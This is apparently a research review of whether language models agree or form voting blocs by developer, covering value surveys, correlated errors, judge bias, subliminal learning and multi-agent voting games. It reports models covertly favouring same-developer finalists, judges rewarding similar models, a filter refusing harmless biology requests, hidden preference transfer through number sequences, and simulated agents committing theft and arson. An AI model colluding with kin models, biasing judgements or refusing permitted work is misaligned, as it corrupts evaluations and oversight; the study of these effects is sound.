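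The result still limits how large a developer gap could be on this questionnaire, because if models from different families already agree at about 92%, models from the same developer can exceed that by at most 8 points. *Who Owns That?* (2026) similarly found that models' judgements about ownership were more alike than people's. Together, these results are good evidence that models form one large cluster with only slight differences between developers, at least on questions like these.

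In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a narrow core of model values at the edge of the human range. They queried each of 106 models 150,000 times and compared the answers with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey. They scored both groups on ten basic values, such as security, tradition and self-direction. Most of the leading models were closest to a type of person who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Only 10.5% of the survey's respondents were of this type.

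However, the reported distances don't fit a single tight cluster. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 was 0.536 from the average human profile and Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.505 from it, so the two models must be at least 0.97 apart, nearly twice the average distance between two people (0.527). Models may differ from the human average in the same direction but by very different amounts.

Models from the same developer were partly similar in these data. Six OpenAI models were between 0.95 and 1.14 from the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 were 0.64 and 0.61 from it. But models at similar distances from the average can differ from it in different directions, and the two Claude models were closest to different human types. DeepSeek's chat model and Moonshot's Kimi K2, at 0.92 and 0.95, resembled the OpenAI models in distance and highest-scoring value. The researchers also found that successive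 models in one family can have different profiles, so two Claude models or two GPT models in a group won't necessarily start with the same values.

### Does country matter more than developer?

A mixed group that appears to split by developer could instead be splitting by country, if Chinese models resemble each other and American models do too. Earlier research had suggested that models reflect their creators' ideology, with Chinese models favouring centralised government and Western models favouring liberal democracy. Barmettler tested this on the Smartvote answers and found no effect of country on the models' positions (p = 0.872). However, the questions concern Swiss issues, such as a national minimum wage, and may not cover the subjects on which country makes a difference.

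In CCD-Bench, the link with country was weak. American models appeared in both broad groups that Rahman and Salam identified. Alibaba's Qwen was in one with Google's and OpenAI's models, and DeepSeek was in the other with Anthropic's and Meta's. Each of the 17 models chose the Nordic answer most often.

A small informal test points the other way. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) asked 12 models for top-three lists, such as the best books or things to do in a city, and scored each model by its agreement with the other eleven. The five Chinese models averaged 0.47 and the six American ones 0.38. Qwen scored 0.38, the same as the American average. Without DeepSeek, which scored 0.59, the Chinese average falls to 0.44.

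The test used a few hundred questions, mostly from the author's own use of the tool, and the author warns that the consensus depends on which models are chosen. It included only one model per developer and did not report how often the Chinese models agreed with each other. The results are a reason to include country in a larger study, but not much evidence of a Chinese bloc.

### When the questions change

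The close agreement on Smartvote did not extend to real ballots. Barmettler also gave models from nine developers the official information for 48 Swiss federal referendums held between 2021 and 2026 and asked for a yes or no. The main analysis excludes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused too often. The other eight had tended to agree most with left-wing parties on Smartvote, but most of them agreed most with the centre and centre-right on the referendums.

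The models also split much more. With German summaries, Llama 4 Maverick voted yes on 65% of the proposals and Grok 4.20 on 6%, so they disagreed on at least 28 of the 48. Part of the change comes from having two possible answers instead of four, which turns mild differences into opposite votes. But many group votes also offer only yes or no, so even if nearly all models agree on a questionnaire, they may still split when they have to vote.

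The language of the prompt also changed some votes. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98% of proposals, while Mistral Large did so on 50%. Mistral voted yes on 17% of proposals in German and 82% in Romansh, although it refused 42% of the Romansh questions. The prompt language could easily determine whether Mistral appeared to side with Grok or with Llama.

Changing the wording within one language also affected the results. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that prompts about social norms or hierarchy shifted models' scores on several values. Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed easily, while those for benevolence and concern for others' welfare hardly changed. Asking models to reason step by step also shifted their values. In Bosnjakovic's test, removing the decoy blanks raised the number of model pairs with a significant difference from 8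 to 18. Gemini models changed order relative to each other, while OpenAI's and xAI's models were more stable. Researchers who compare developers with a single prompt may therefore be measuring how the models react to that prompt as much as what they favour.

Researchers also have to decide how to count refusals. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the short German ballot questions but only 13% when it received the full booklet text. For Smartvote, Barmettler dropped four models that refused more than a quarter of the questions, two of them Gemini models, and treated any remaining missing answer as the midpoint of the scale. Under that rule, two models that both refuse a question count as agreeing perfectly, so a developer's models could look like a bloc because they refuse the same questions, even if they never gave the same answer.

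Refusals can also make models from one developer disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues traced many of the disagreements between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biology to a safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus. The filter blocked harmless requests, such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. A study of blocs should report refusals separately and check whether it finds the same clusters after removing the questions that models refused.

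### Is Grok an exception?

xAI's Grok looks like the clearest outlier in Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*. They put eight models through 20 role-played political conflicts, each with four stages and rising pressure to take a side. Three judge models scored the responses for ten traits, which the researchers combined into a scale from −100 for fully conservative to 100 for fully liberal. Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok averaged −7.81.

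Grok's scores varied widely across the 20 scenarios (standard deviation 30.83), and their average was not significantly different from zero, the centre of the scale (p = 0.27). The uncertainty range for that average, about −22 to 7, is still well below the score of the nearest other model, Claude, at 24.79. The data are therefore stronger evidence that Grok differs from the other models than that it is right-wing. The paper also gives overall scores of −17.84 and −22.7 for Grok, so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

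The centre of the scale is doubtful, because the judges gave a deliberately balanced response a score of 15.5. Measured from that score, Grok is about 23 points to the right, and Llama, the most liberal model, is about 23 points to the left. Grok is still the only model to the right, but it is no more extreme than Llama.

Other tests place Grok differently. Bosnjakovic found that it usually fell in the middle of the four developers' models, and Rahman and Salam grouped it with models from Google, OpenAI and others. Grok was again unusual on the Swiss referendums. It voted no on 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive choice and 94% of those where yes was the conservative one, so it wasn't siding with the right. Barmettler interprets this as aversion to change.

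PoliticsBench and the referendums each used only one Grok model, a different version in each case, so neither can show whether xAI's models would form a bloc.

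## Why would models agree, within and across developers?

Most models agree with each other, whichever developer trained them, and models from the same developer often agree slightly more. These two patterns may have different causes, because something all models share, such as text from the web, can't by itself explain why models from the same developer agree more.

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a very large amount of text, which produces a base model. In later stages, called fine-tuning or post-training, the developer trains the base model on example answers and on feedback about which answers are better. Some developers base that feedback on written principles for how their models should behave. At any stage, some of the training text may come from another developer's model.

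Each of these could make models agree, but not the same models:

| Possible cause | Which models should agree more |
|---|---|
| Pretraining on much the same web text | nearly all models, whatever the developer |
| A shared base model or architecture (the design of the network) | all models built on it, including those that other developers fine-tuned |
| Training on another model's outputs | the model that learned from the outputs and the model that wrote them |
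| A developer's own principles and feedback | that developer's models, mainly on questions that the principles cover |

Models with similar skill can also agree, on wrong answers as well as right ones. Identity labels may increase agreement once models interact, but they can't explain why models agree when they answer alone.

### How often do models make the same mistake?

Wrong answers are a good place to look for shared causes, because two models can agree on a right answer just by being competent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Stanford's HELM (71 models, 14,042 questions). For each pair of models, they counted how often both picked the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong.

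When two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option an average of 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face and 60% on HELM. If they had chosen among the wrong options at random, they would have agreed 12.7% and 33.3% of the time. Chance agreement is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while HELM's have four. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on HELM agreed more often than chance.

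However, even unrelated models would make the same mistake more often than if they chose at random, because some wrong options are tempting and others are absurd.

In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs themselves and checked whether the models' ratings differed from theirs in the same direction.

They then ran a regression on each dataset, which estimates how much a feature of a pair adds to its agreement when the other features stay fixed:

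| | Hugging Face | HELM | Résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same company | 0.066 | 0.022 | 0.021 (not significant) |
| Same architecture | 0.076 | not included | not included |
| Both models one standard deviation above average in accuracy | 0.050 | 0.136 | 0.086 |
| Share of the variation explained | 34% | 61% | 42% |

The accuracy row is the sum of three regression terms, one for each model's accuracy and one for the combination. For résumés, accuracy means how closely a model's ratings follow human ratings, and the effects are on a correlation instead of a percentage.

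Sharing a company raises two models' agreement on mistakes by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM. On HELM, high accuracy in both models raises it about six times as much as a shared company does. If the count also includes questions that models got right, sharing a company adds only 1.2 points to agreement on HELM.

In the résumé results, the effect of a shared company is 0.034 and significant when researchers compare the models' ratings, but it could be due to chance (p = 0.092) when they compare departures from the human ratings. The first result is more relevant to blocs because a vote count uses the models' ratings, whether or not people would agree with them.

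All the significance levels may be too favourable. The 349 models on Hugging Face make 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so the pairs are far from independent. The reported standard errors don't appear to account for this.

The company effect also means different things on the two leaderboards. On Hugging Face, many people fine-tune other developers' base models, so two models can share an architecture without sharing a developer. This lets the regression estimate the two effects separately, although a shared architecture doesn't always mean a shared base model. The HELM regression has no term for architecture because developers of proprietary models often don't disclose it. The 2.2-point company effect on HELM may therefore come from a shared base model, shared data, shared principles or all three.

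Some pairs agree much more often than these averages suggest. Two of Meta's Llama models picked the same option on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, probably because one is a version of the other that can also process images. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, did so on 99.87%. They were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, so that figure is based on many questions. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two models. On a panel, they would form an almost perfect bloc that no one could identify from the developers' names.

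### Why do accurate models agree more?

One explanation is that better models rule out the absurd options, so their errors fall more often on the same tempting one, even if the models have no training in common. Suppose a question has three wrong options, one of them tempting. When a weak model errs, it picks the tempting option 40% of the time and each of the others 30%. If two weak models both err and their choices are unrelated, they pick the same wrong option 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). When a strong model errs, it picks the tempting option 80% of the time and each of the others 10%, so two strong models that both err match 66% of the time.

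If the answer key is wrong on a question, two strong models would both choose the option that is actually correct, and the leaderboard would count this as a shared error.

Strong models could also have more similar training. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. They used CAPA, their measure of agreement beyond what two models' accuracies predict. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

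Every comparison was between models from different developers, so the trend can't be explained by a developer reusing its own data or base model, though it could be explained by training on another developer's outputs. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason. Tempting wrong answers could still be a reason, because a question can be hard without having one wrong answer that stands out.

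The trend was stronger among models that had been through instruction tuning, which trains a base model to follow requests. Later training may make models more alike even when they come from different developers. Goel and colleagues also studied models that use Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer architecture, and concluded that a different architecture may not be enough to make models make different mistakes.

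If strong models keep converging, agreement between developers will rise, leaving less room for a developer gap. A simulation by Kim and colleagues illustrates how similar agreement within and between developers already is. Each of up to 20 firms used a model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 independent rankings, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm picked one of the 20 models at random, about 20% got none. The share was somewhat higher both when all firms used models from one company and when they used the newest models from different companies.

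Shared mistakes can make a judge favour models that resemble it. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama got more of the same questions right when they were multiple-choice (51% against 41%). Across all nine judges, the average correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score the judge gave it was 0.84. More accurate models were also more similar to the judges, which explains part of this correlation. With accuracy controlled for, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65.

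A judge can produce this result without recognising a related model, simply by accepting wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used a judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. This overrated models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones.

### Similar answers to open questions

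Multiple-choice questions leave little room for disagreement, so open-ended requests should be a harder test of whether models think alike. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar the lists were, with 1 meaning identical.

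Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max, which come from two Chinese developers, had one of the highest values (0.82). DeepSeek-V3 was almost as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81). When asked to describe a collection of phone cases, both models used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

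Shared web data could explain why models from different developers are so similar, and training on another model's outputs could explain why some pairs of models are unusually close. Jiang and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not test them, because developers keep training details secret.

The similarity scores of 0.71 to 0.82 between models from different developers are less impressive than they look. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Answers from different developers' models are therefore only slightly to moderately more similar than answers that share only the prompt and a general style.

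Models still converge to some extent when researchers count the ideas in their answers. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. The share was 90.2% in answers that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 other models.

But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study measured how often they do so today. The models may be copying a human habit found in all their training data, or their answers may be less varied than people's. Telling which would require a comparison with people. Schaeffer and colleagues tried one in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

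### Predicting shared mistakes from the way models write

Two answers can mean the same thing but have very different structures. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether such differences predict which models will make the same mistakes. They use "generative process" to mean the way a model produces its answers, not the way a developer produced the model.

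They used 38 models from 20 developers and their answers to 100 open-ended prompts. The basic measure is the normalised compression distance between two answers x and y:

distance = (C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / the larger of C(x) and C(y)

C is the size of a text after a program compresses it, and xy is the two texts joined. Suppose x compresses to 200 bytes and y to 250. If the joined text compresses to 400 bytes, the distance is 0.8. If it compresses to only 300, because the program reuses patterns from x in y, the distance is 0.4.

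Length and choice of characters also affect this distance. The researchers therefore shuffled the bytes in each answer, which changes their order but preserves both of these, and measured the distances again. They then subtracted the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the shuffled texts. The remainder reflects how the answers are ordered and structured.

They then gave the models ten benchmarks with unrelated questions and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. Their baseline used the wrong answers of the other 36 models, so unlike random choice, it accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others.

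Pairs of models that wrote more differently shared fewer mistakes. The correlation averaged −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122) after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. It was negative on all ten benchmarks, but the intervals for individual benchmarks excluded zero on only four. With two better measures of meaning, the average correlation weakened to −0.128 and −0.106. The effect is modest, but it was larger when the researchers subtracted each model's own average from both variables, so it seems to come from how particular pairs are related.

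The measure is still useful in practice. Five-model panels that Tieman and Markou chose for diversity gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for panels of equally accurate models.

Tieman and Markou suspect that models have little diversity because they share data, have similar architectures and perhaps were trained on other models' outputs, but they call this an intuition. The measure uses only outputs, so two models could score as close for any of these reasons.

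### What passes from one model to another?

Microsoft's Phi-4 is a well-documented case of training on the output of another developer's model. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) says that language models wrote most of Phi-4's training data. The team created 50 kinds of datasets from such text, with about 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total. The report names OpenAI's GPT-4o as Phi-4's teacher and says that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4, meaning that they learned to reproduce its abilities from its outputs.

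Language models also influenced the rest of the data. The team chose the best web pages using filters trained on about a million judgements by language models. In post-training, a language model helped select the best of several answers to a prompt. A teacher model's preferences can thus affect which human texts a student model is trained on, in addition to the text the teacher generates.

This could explain why Phi-4 came so close to GPT-4.1 on CCD-Bench. But Phi-4 also learned from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and from Wikipedia, which many other developers use too. It also scored higher than its teacher, GPT-4o, on graduate-level science questions (56.1 against 50.6) and competition mathematics (80.4 against 74.6), so it did not simply copy GPT-4o.

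Experiments show that specific answers can pass from one model to another. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, for 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. They looked at test questions that the small model got right but the large model got wrong even after training on correct answers. When the large model was trained on the small model's answers instead, it got 42.2% of these questions right. They conclude that it had picked up knowledge from the small model.

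Preferences may pass between models even through text that doesn't mention them. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love cats and had it write sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers then named cats as its favourite animal more often. If this worked equally well between any two models, it could spread opinions from one developer's models to another's without anyone noticing.

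So far, the effect seems much weaker when teacher and student have different base models:

- In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen student of a Qwen teacher named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers. A Llama student of the same teacher did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 before training.
- *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model, in either direction.
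- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the teacher's own base model became better at counting letters by training on answers to unrelated requests. A student with a different base model, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, about the same as a control (9.3%).

However, transfer may not require a shared base model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) varied the models' starting weights, data, size and architecture separately and found that transfer could occur when any one of them differed.

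The effect is also fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model. It disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. It also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. One student model named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the instructions were the same as in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them, close to the 8.9% before training.

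Subliminal learning is therefore a weak explanation for agreement between developers, and a somewhat better one for agreement among a single developer's models that share a base. Ordinary text probably matters more. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* notes earlier findings that preferences transfer to other model families more readily through natural language than through numbers, and most of what developers take from other models is natural language.

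### Base model or later training?

A developer's principles and feedback affect later training, so their influence depends on how much that training can change a model. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested this for 32 cognitive biases, such as letting an irrelevant number sway an estimate. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two sets of example instructions and answers, three times per combination, and compared the resulting patterns of bias.

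Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same instruction data. The average distance was 1.18 between models that shared a base and 1.33 between models that did not, a gap of 0.14. For instruction data, the distances were 1.24 and 1.28, a gap of about 0.05, roughly a third as large. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

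This is probably the closest existing experiment to the one needed to explain developer blocs, but it doesn't test the cause most specific to a developer, which is feedback based on written principles. Its instruction data consisted of general tasks and conversations. Biases in reasoning may also be harder to change than opinions on policy. Since OLMo and T5 differ in both pretraining data and architecture, the experiment can't show which of the two matters.

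The evidence that written principles affect agreement is indirect. Claude and OpenAI models favoured different values in the tests by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, which could be due to different principles or different training data. If several developers adopt similar principles, feedback training could increase agreement between their models. That would fit the stronger convergence that Goel and colleagues saw in instruction-tuned models.

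### Separating the causes

Existing comparisons of released models can separate the effect of accuracy on agreement from the effect of sharing a developer. Where developers publish the details, they can also separate the effect of architecture from that of sharing a developer. They can't separate the effect of training data from that of principles, because models from the same developer usually have much of both in common. They also can't detect training on another model's outputs if the developer hasn't disclosed it. Even the effect of accuracy is uncertain, since the most accurate models tend to be recent, and recent models may have learned from more text that other models wrote.

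An experiment would have to vary the causes independently. For example, researchers could collect two different bodies of text and pretrain four base models on each, starting from different random weights. They could then train two copies of every base model with feedback, one copy under each of two sets of written principles. This would give 16 models with the same architecture and size. Each model would vote alone on the same motions, and the researchers would compare five kinds of pairs. Here is how the results might look:

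| What the two models share | Number of pairs | Agreement (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32 | 0.60 |
| Principles only | 32 | 0.66 |
| Pretraining data only | 24 | 0.70 |
| Pretraining data and principles | 24 | 0.76 |
| The same base model, but not principles | 8 | 0.78 |

In this example, shared principles raise agreement by 0.06, from 0.60 to 0.66. Shared data adds 0.10, and starting from the same base model adds another 0.08 beyond the effect of sharing its data. Principles add the least of the three, but they would add the most if they were the main source of developer blocs.

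The number of base models matters more than the number of motions. There are 35 ways to divide eight base models into two groups of four, so the smallest possible p-value for the effect of data is 1/35, or 2.9%. With three base models per body of text, there would be only ten ways to divide them, and no result could be significant at the 5% level.

To test whether training on another model's outputs causes agreement, the researchers could repeat the experiment with text from an outside teacher model mixed into the training data. They would mainly check whether the new models agree more with the teacher, and not only with each other. Some motions should concern subjects that the teacher's text never mentions, to check whether the new models have picked up general views or only specific answers.

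The motions should also include some that the principles address and some that they don't. Principles about honesty, for example, should increase agreement on whether to mislead a customer but have little effect on whether to close a street to cars. If agreement rose equally on both kinds of motion, that would suggest that feedback training had changed something broader, such as how readily the models vote yes.

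Pretraining eight models is expensive, so the first versions of this experiment would probably use small ones. Large developers could run part of it more cheaply by training copies of one existing base model under different principles. That would measure the effect of principles at full scale, but it wouldn't show how that effect compares with the effect of data.

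## Do models favour their developer's other models when they compete for votes?

In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), language models played a voting game similar to the television show *Survivor*. Eliminated players chose the winner, and those from the same developer as a finalist were somewhat more likely than the others to vote for that finalist. The game hid which model was behind each player, so visible model names can't explain this.

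Each game had seven players. A random draw picked them from a changing pool of models, 49 in all over 999 games. Two players could come from the same developer, but no model ever played against a copy of itself. Each of the first five rounds had four steps:

1. Each player in turn chose another for a private talk.
2. Every player gave a speech to the group about why it should stay.
3. Every player voted in private to remove someone and explained its vote. The player with the most votes left, and a random draw settled ties.
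4. All seven players, including those already out, updated their memory of the game.

The two remaining players then gave final speeches, and the other five voted for one of them. To win, a player had to survive without making enemies of the players it helped to remove. The models got no explicit reward for winning, and Murphy warns that they might behave differently if more were at stake.

### Separating favouritism from popularity

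Murphy looked only at games in which the two finalists came from different developers. For each pair of a voter and a finalist, a regression estimated how likely the voter was to choose that finalist:

vote = intercept for the finalist's developer + β × same developer + error

Here "vote" is 1 if the voter chose the finalist and 0 if not, and "same developer" is 1 if the two share a developer and 0 if not. The intercept is the support that a developer's finalists get from other developers' models. β is the extra support they get from their own developer's models.

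Without the intercepts, popularity could look like favouritism. Suppose every final is between an OpenAI model and an xAI model, and all voters pick the OpenAI model 60% of the time. Of 100 voters, 40 are OpenAI models, 10 are xAI models and 50 come from other developers. Finalists win the vote in 56% of voter-finalist pairs that share a developer and 48% of pairs that don't, an 8-point gap even though no voter favours its own developer. The intercepts remove this gap by comparing OpenAI voters with other voters only on OpenAI finalists, and doing the same for every other developer.

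With the intercepts included, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to back a finalist from its own developer (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The estimate uses 3,601 voter-finalist pairs. A second regression gave each developer its own β:

| Finalist's developer | Support from other developers' models | Extra support from its own developer's models (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61% | 15.7 | 10.2 to 21.3 |
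| Google | 41% | 10.4 | −3.0 to 23.7 |
| xAI | 41% | 7.5 | −2.1 to 17.1 |
| All others | 45% | 3.8 | −6.7 to 14.3 |
| Anthropic | 50% | 3.7 | −1.7 to 9.1 |

The second column comes from the first regression, so it doesn't add up exactly with the third.

Only OpenAI's effect is significant on its own. Murphy describes the preference as concentrated among Google, OpenAI and xAI finalists, but the intervals for Google and xAI include both zero and Anthropic's estimate. OpenAI's interval lies entirely above Anthropic's, so those two developers probably differ.

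The 8.3-point gap slightly overstates how much more likely models are than a neutral voter to back their own developer's finalist, because the comparison group includes voters who share a developer with the rival finalist. Suppose the true difference is 7 points, and one in five voters in the comparison group shares the rival's developer. Those voters would be 7 points less likely than a neutral voter to back the first finalist, which would lower the group's average support by 1.4 points, so the regression would estimate a gap of 8.4 points.

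A single intercept per developer also treats all of that developer's models as equally popular. OpenAI's 11 models ranged from GPT-5.5, by far the best player, to o4-mini, near the bottom of the ranking. If GPT-5.5 faced juries with more OpenAI members than o4-mini did, part of GPT-5.5's popularity would be counted as favouritism. An intercept for each finalist and each opponent would deal with this, and the public game logs contain the data needed to fit them.

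The ranking assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing. Murphy acknowledges that the voting preference calls this assumption into question.

### Why would a hidden relative get more votes?

A voter might simply prefer a speech written in a style like its own, just as judge models tend to favour answers from similar models. Del Giudice and colleagues note a dispute over whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it or because they find it easy to predict. In Agent Island, familiarity would be enough to produce this preference, since it doesn't depend on recognising who wrote the speech.

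Models from one developer may also share standards for good play. In a sample game that Murphy published, one player proposed voting against "whoever gives the weakest/most evasive pitch", and each finalist argued that it had behaved more consistently than the other. If a developer's training makes its models value consistency, they will reward finalists that play consistently, and those may often be models from the same developer. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* calls such tendencies "strategic personalities" and attributes them to training.

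A developer's models don't always play alike. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), where models wrote strategies for games of cooperation, Google's Flash model was more aggressive and its Pro model more cooperative. In some comparisons, the gap between them was larger than the gaps between developers.

Players might instead recognise a model from their own developer by its writing. Models do notice similar wording, but in the sample game it made one of them suspicious. Two players, PXBB and XTFR, criticised talk of alliances in nearly identical phrases. A third, QSZX, called this "coordination pretending to be principle" and voted against XTFR. QSZX took the similarity as a sign of a secret deal and didn't mention a shared developer.

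Experiments with visible names also give little support to the idea that players recognise their relatives. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) told models which family the other agent belonged to and measured how considerately they behaved, for example whether they comforted a distressed agent. Claude and Gemini were more considerate towards their own family, and Grok was less considerate towards its own. In Agent Island, Anthropic's effect is small and xAI's estimate is positive, though uncertain. If players recognised their relatives and treated them as they do when names are visible, the Agent Island results should look more like those of Cassel and colleagues. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different models and measured different behaviour.

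Alliances from earlier rounds could also affect the final vote. In the sample game, ZJLW and XTFR agreed in a first-round talk not to vote against each other. Models with similar styles or standards may find it easier to make such pacts, and a voter may then reward a finalist who kept a pact or punish one who broke it. XTFR voted against ZJLW in round 5, and ZJLW then became one of the five voters who decided whether XTFR would win.

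The public logs are best suited to testing this last explanation. They contain the models' identities, private messages, speeches, votes and stated reasons. Researchers could check whether models from one developer make more pacts with each other. They could then add to the regression whether the finalist had a pact with the voter and whether it had voted to remove the voter. If the 8.3 points shrank, earlier dealings would explain at least part of the preference. The first private talk of each game offers a control. The player that chooses first has not yet read anything from the others, so it should pick models from its own developer no more often than chance.

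To look for recognition, researchers could check whether the players' stated reasons include guesses about who is who. Finding no guesses wouldn't rule out recognition, since models don't always mention what influences them. In most transcripts that Cassel and colleagues examined, Claude didn't mention the other agent's identity, even though it behaved differently towards models from its own family.

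Style and standards are harder to separate using the logs alone, because every speech reflects both. An unrelated model could reword the final speeches without changing their claims, and models that didn't play could then vote on both versions. These voters would have no history with the finalists, so pacts couldn't affect the result. If they still favoured finalists from their own developer after the rewording, that would point to shared standards.

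### From one final vote to a lasting bloc

Favouritism of this size would produce only a very weak voting bloc. Suppose two OpenAI voters each back an OpenAI finalist 58.3% of the time, while neutral voters are evenly split. If their votes are otherwise unrelated, the two agree 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for one of them and a neutral voter. With OpenAI's larger effect of 15.7 points, they still agree only 54.9% of the time. When neither finalist is an OpenAI model, this preference does not make them more likely to agree.

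The final vote also happens only once, so it can't show whether the same voters would vote together again on another question. Del Giudice and colleagues found no developer blocs in cooperative games without labels, so the preference may also depend on the models competing.

The elimination votes are more useful here because they repeat. By their own accounts, PXBB and XTFR voted against the same player in each round from 2 to 5, and both reached the final. A lasting bloc would produce this kind of pattern, but the published excerpt doesn't identify the two models. Researchers could check the full logs to see whether pairs from one developer vote together in this way more often than other pairs. Murphy lists searching for clusters of collaborating models as future work.

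Such a search should use the recorded votes, because players can be wrong about who is working together. In round 3, FDDZ accused ZJLW, XTFR and PXBB of voting as a bloc against QSZX in round 2, but ZJLW said it had voted against a different player.

### Other games with alliances

*Elimination Game Benchmark*, by lechmazur, describes a similar contest in which eight models play under the labels P1 to P8. Each round, they speak in public, rank the others as partners for private talks, exchange three short messages with a partner, and vote in secret. The published results include how often each model betrays a partner and how often partners betray it, but they don't compare partners from the same developer with other partners. The rankings could be used for that comparison, because they show which partners each model ranks highest. The leaderboard includes five OpenAI models and four Claude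 models, so there should be many pairs from the same developer.

Only one player can win, so every alliance has to end. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped its closest ally because the ally was "too strategically strong to face in the final rounds". A developer alliance would therefore be easier to find in the early rounds than at the end.

*SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes two games of this type among its 22 social games. It records, for example, whether a model that calls for a vote against a player then votes that way itself. These results are also per model, but the ten models come from only three developers and each pair of models meets about equally often, so the records would suit a comparison by developer.

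*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* studies alliances as a formal game. Six agents, two running on each of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3, sorted themselves into groups to answer a question. In each round, one agent could move to another group. An arrangement counted as Nash-stable if no agent would choose to move to another group or work alone. Games ended in a stable arrangement 73.2% of the time when the prompt guided agents through the benefits and drawbacks of each group, compared with 41.8% with a plain prompt.

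The study compares mixed groups with groups from a single developer, but it doesn't report which agents joined which. Its payoffs would also make any developer preference hard to interpret:

value of a group = average of the best scores in three skills − 0.15 × (number of members)^1.3

The members share this value equally. With the skill scores in the paper, the first GPT-4 agent gets 0.57 on its own, 0.18 with the other GPT-4 agent and 0.19 with its best Claude partner. Every agent would do best alone, so the formula gave none of them a reason to join a group. They may have formed groups anyway because the prompt encouraged them to look for complementary skills. In one example, a GPT-4 agent joined the other GPT-4 agent and a Claude agent, explaining that its mathematical skill complemented their factual knowledge.

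*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) followed simulated societies of ten agents for fifteen days. Four societies each ran on a single model, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. A fifth had two Claude, two GPT-5-mini, three Grok and three Gemini agents. Agents could make proposals in a town hall, and a proposal passed if it got 70% of the vote.

In the Claude world, 98% of the 332 votes were in favour. At that rate, two votes would match by chance about 96% of the time, so the high agreement isn't evidence of a bloc. In the Gemini world, the share in favour was between 55% and 85%, so copies of one model can disagree fairly often.

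Akkil and colleagues report votes and relationships only for each world as a whole, so the results can't show whether agents in the mixed world voted with others from the same developer. The paper does list rule-breaking by agent. Two of the three Gemini agents committed 216 of the 237 thefts, assaults and acts of arson, and the third committed only three. All three ran on the same model but had different roles.

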